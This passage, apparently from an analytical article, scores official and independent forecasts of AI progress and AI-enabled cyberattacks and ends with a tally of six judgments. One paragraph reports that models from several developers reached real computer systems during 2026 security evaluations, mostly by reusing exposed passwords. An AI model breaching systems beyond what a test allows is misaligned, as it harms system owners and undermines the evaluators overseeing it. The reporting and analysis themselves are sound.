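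The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It thinks attackers will probably also be using AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Something close to this was already happening in November 2026. A forecast that something will happen "by 2028" is still correct if it happens two years early, but a company that planned around that date would have prepared too late.

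During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. No institute appears to have published a dated forecast of such breaches, so there is no forecast of model misbehaviour to compare with what happened. The NCSC's assessments dealt with what attackers would do with AI and did not consider what a developer's own model might do during a test. An institute that published nothing about a danger may have judged it unlikely, warned the developer privately, or never considered it.

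### Did outside forecasters do better?

Like AISI, many outsiders expected slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a tournament for AI experts and for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

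The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting rapid progress, has also moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels remain far more cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked them when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

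These two forecasts concern different milestones, and neither predicted date has arrived. The AI Futures Project's move to an earlier date could also prove wrong. If progress stalls in 2027, the project will have erred toward alarm just after concluding that its previous forecast was too slow.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for some thirty governments, has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. The experts finished the first full edition in early December 2024 and published it at the end of January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced much stronger results from its o3 model, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. Updates between annual editions began later in 2025. The reports mostly set out evidence and disagreements among experts, so they contain few forecasts that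 could be judged right or wrong.

### A tally of six

Only six of these official judgments are clear enough in both meaning and outcome to score, and several of those scores are debatable.

| Source and date | Judgment | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| AISI, November 2025 | Length of hacking tasks doubles every 8 months | New estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026 | Too slow |
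| AISI, February 2026 | It doubles every 4.7 months | The next two models were well above the trend | Too slow |
| AISI's chief executive, 2026 | Zero Energy will hold for a lot longer | Two models solved it when first tested | Too late |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025 | No clear sign of them by then | Apparently right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Models carried out much of such an attack in tests in 2026 | Probably too reassuring |
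| **Real-world harm** | | | |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | AI will transform cyber operations within months | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September | Roughly right on timing |
| **Misbehaviour** | | | |
| – | No dated public forecast | – | – |

Four of the six assessments erred toward reassurance, two were about right, and none erred toward alarm. The six exclude CAISI's estimates of how far China lags, because evaluators still disagree about the true figure; the forecasts for 2028, because it is too early to judge them; and the NCSC's 2024 forecast of more attacks, because nobody can count the attacks.

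The four-to-nothing tally is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only the first three entries come from an AI institute, and all three are from AISI and concern hacking. AISI never offered the first two as forecasts. The three also share a single cause, which is that hacking ability improved faster in 2026 than it had before. Wohlstetter's 51 predictions of Soviet forces had the same weakness on a larger scale. Even if the three were independent coin tosses, they would all land the same way one time in four.

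Timing also biases the count toward errors of reassurance. When an institute underrates a model's abilities, the next test can expose the mistake within weeks, but a warning that criminals will attack a hospital or a power station within two years cannot be proved false until the two years are up. The NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in November 2026, so if those warnings are false alarms, a count like this one will not include them until late 2028.
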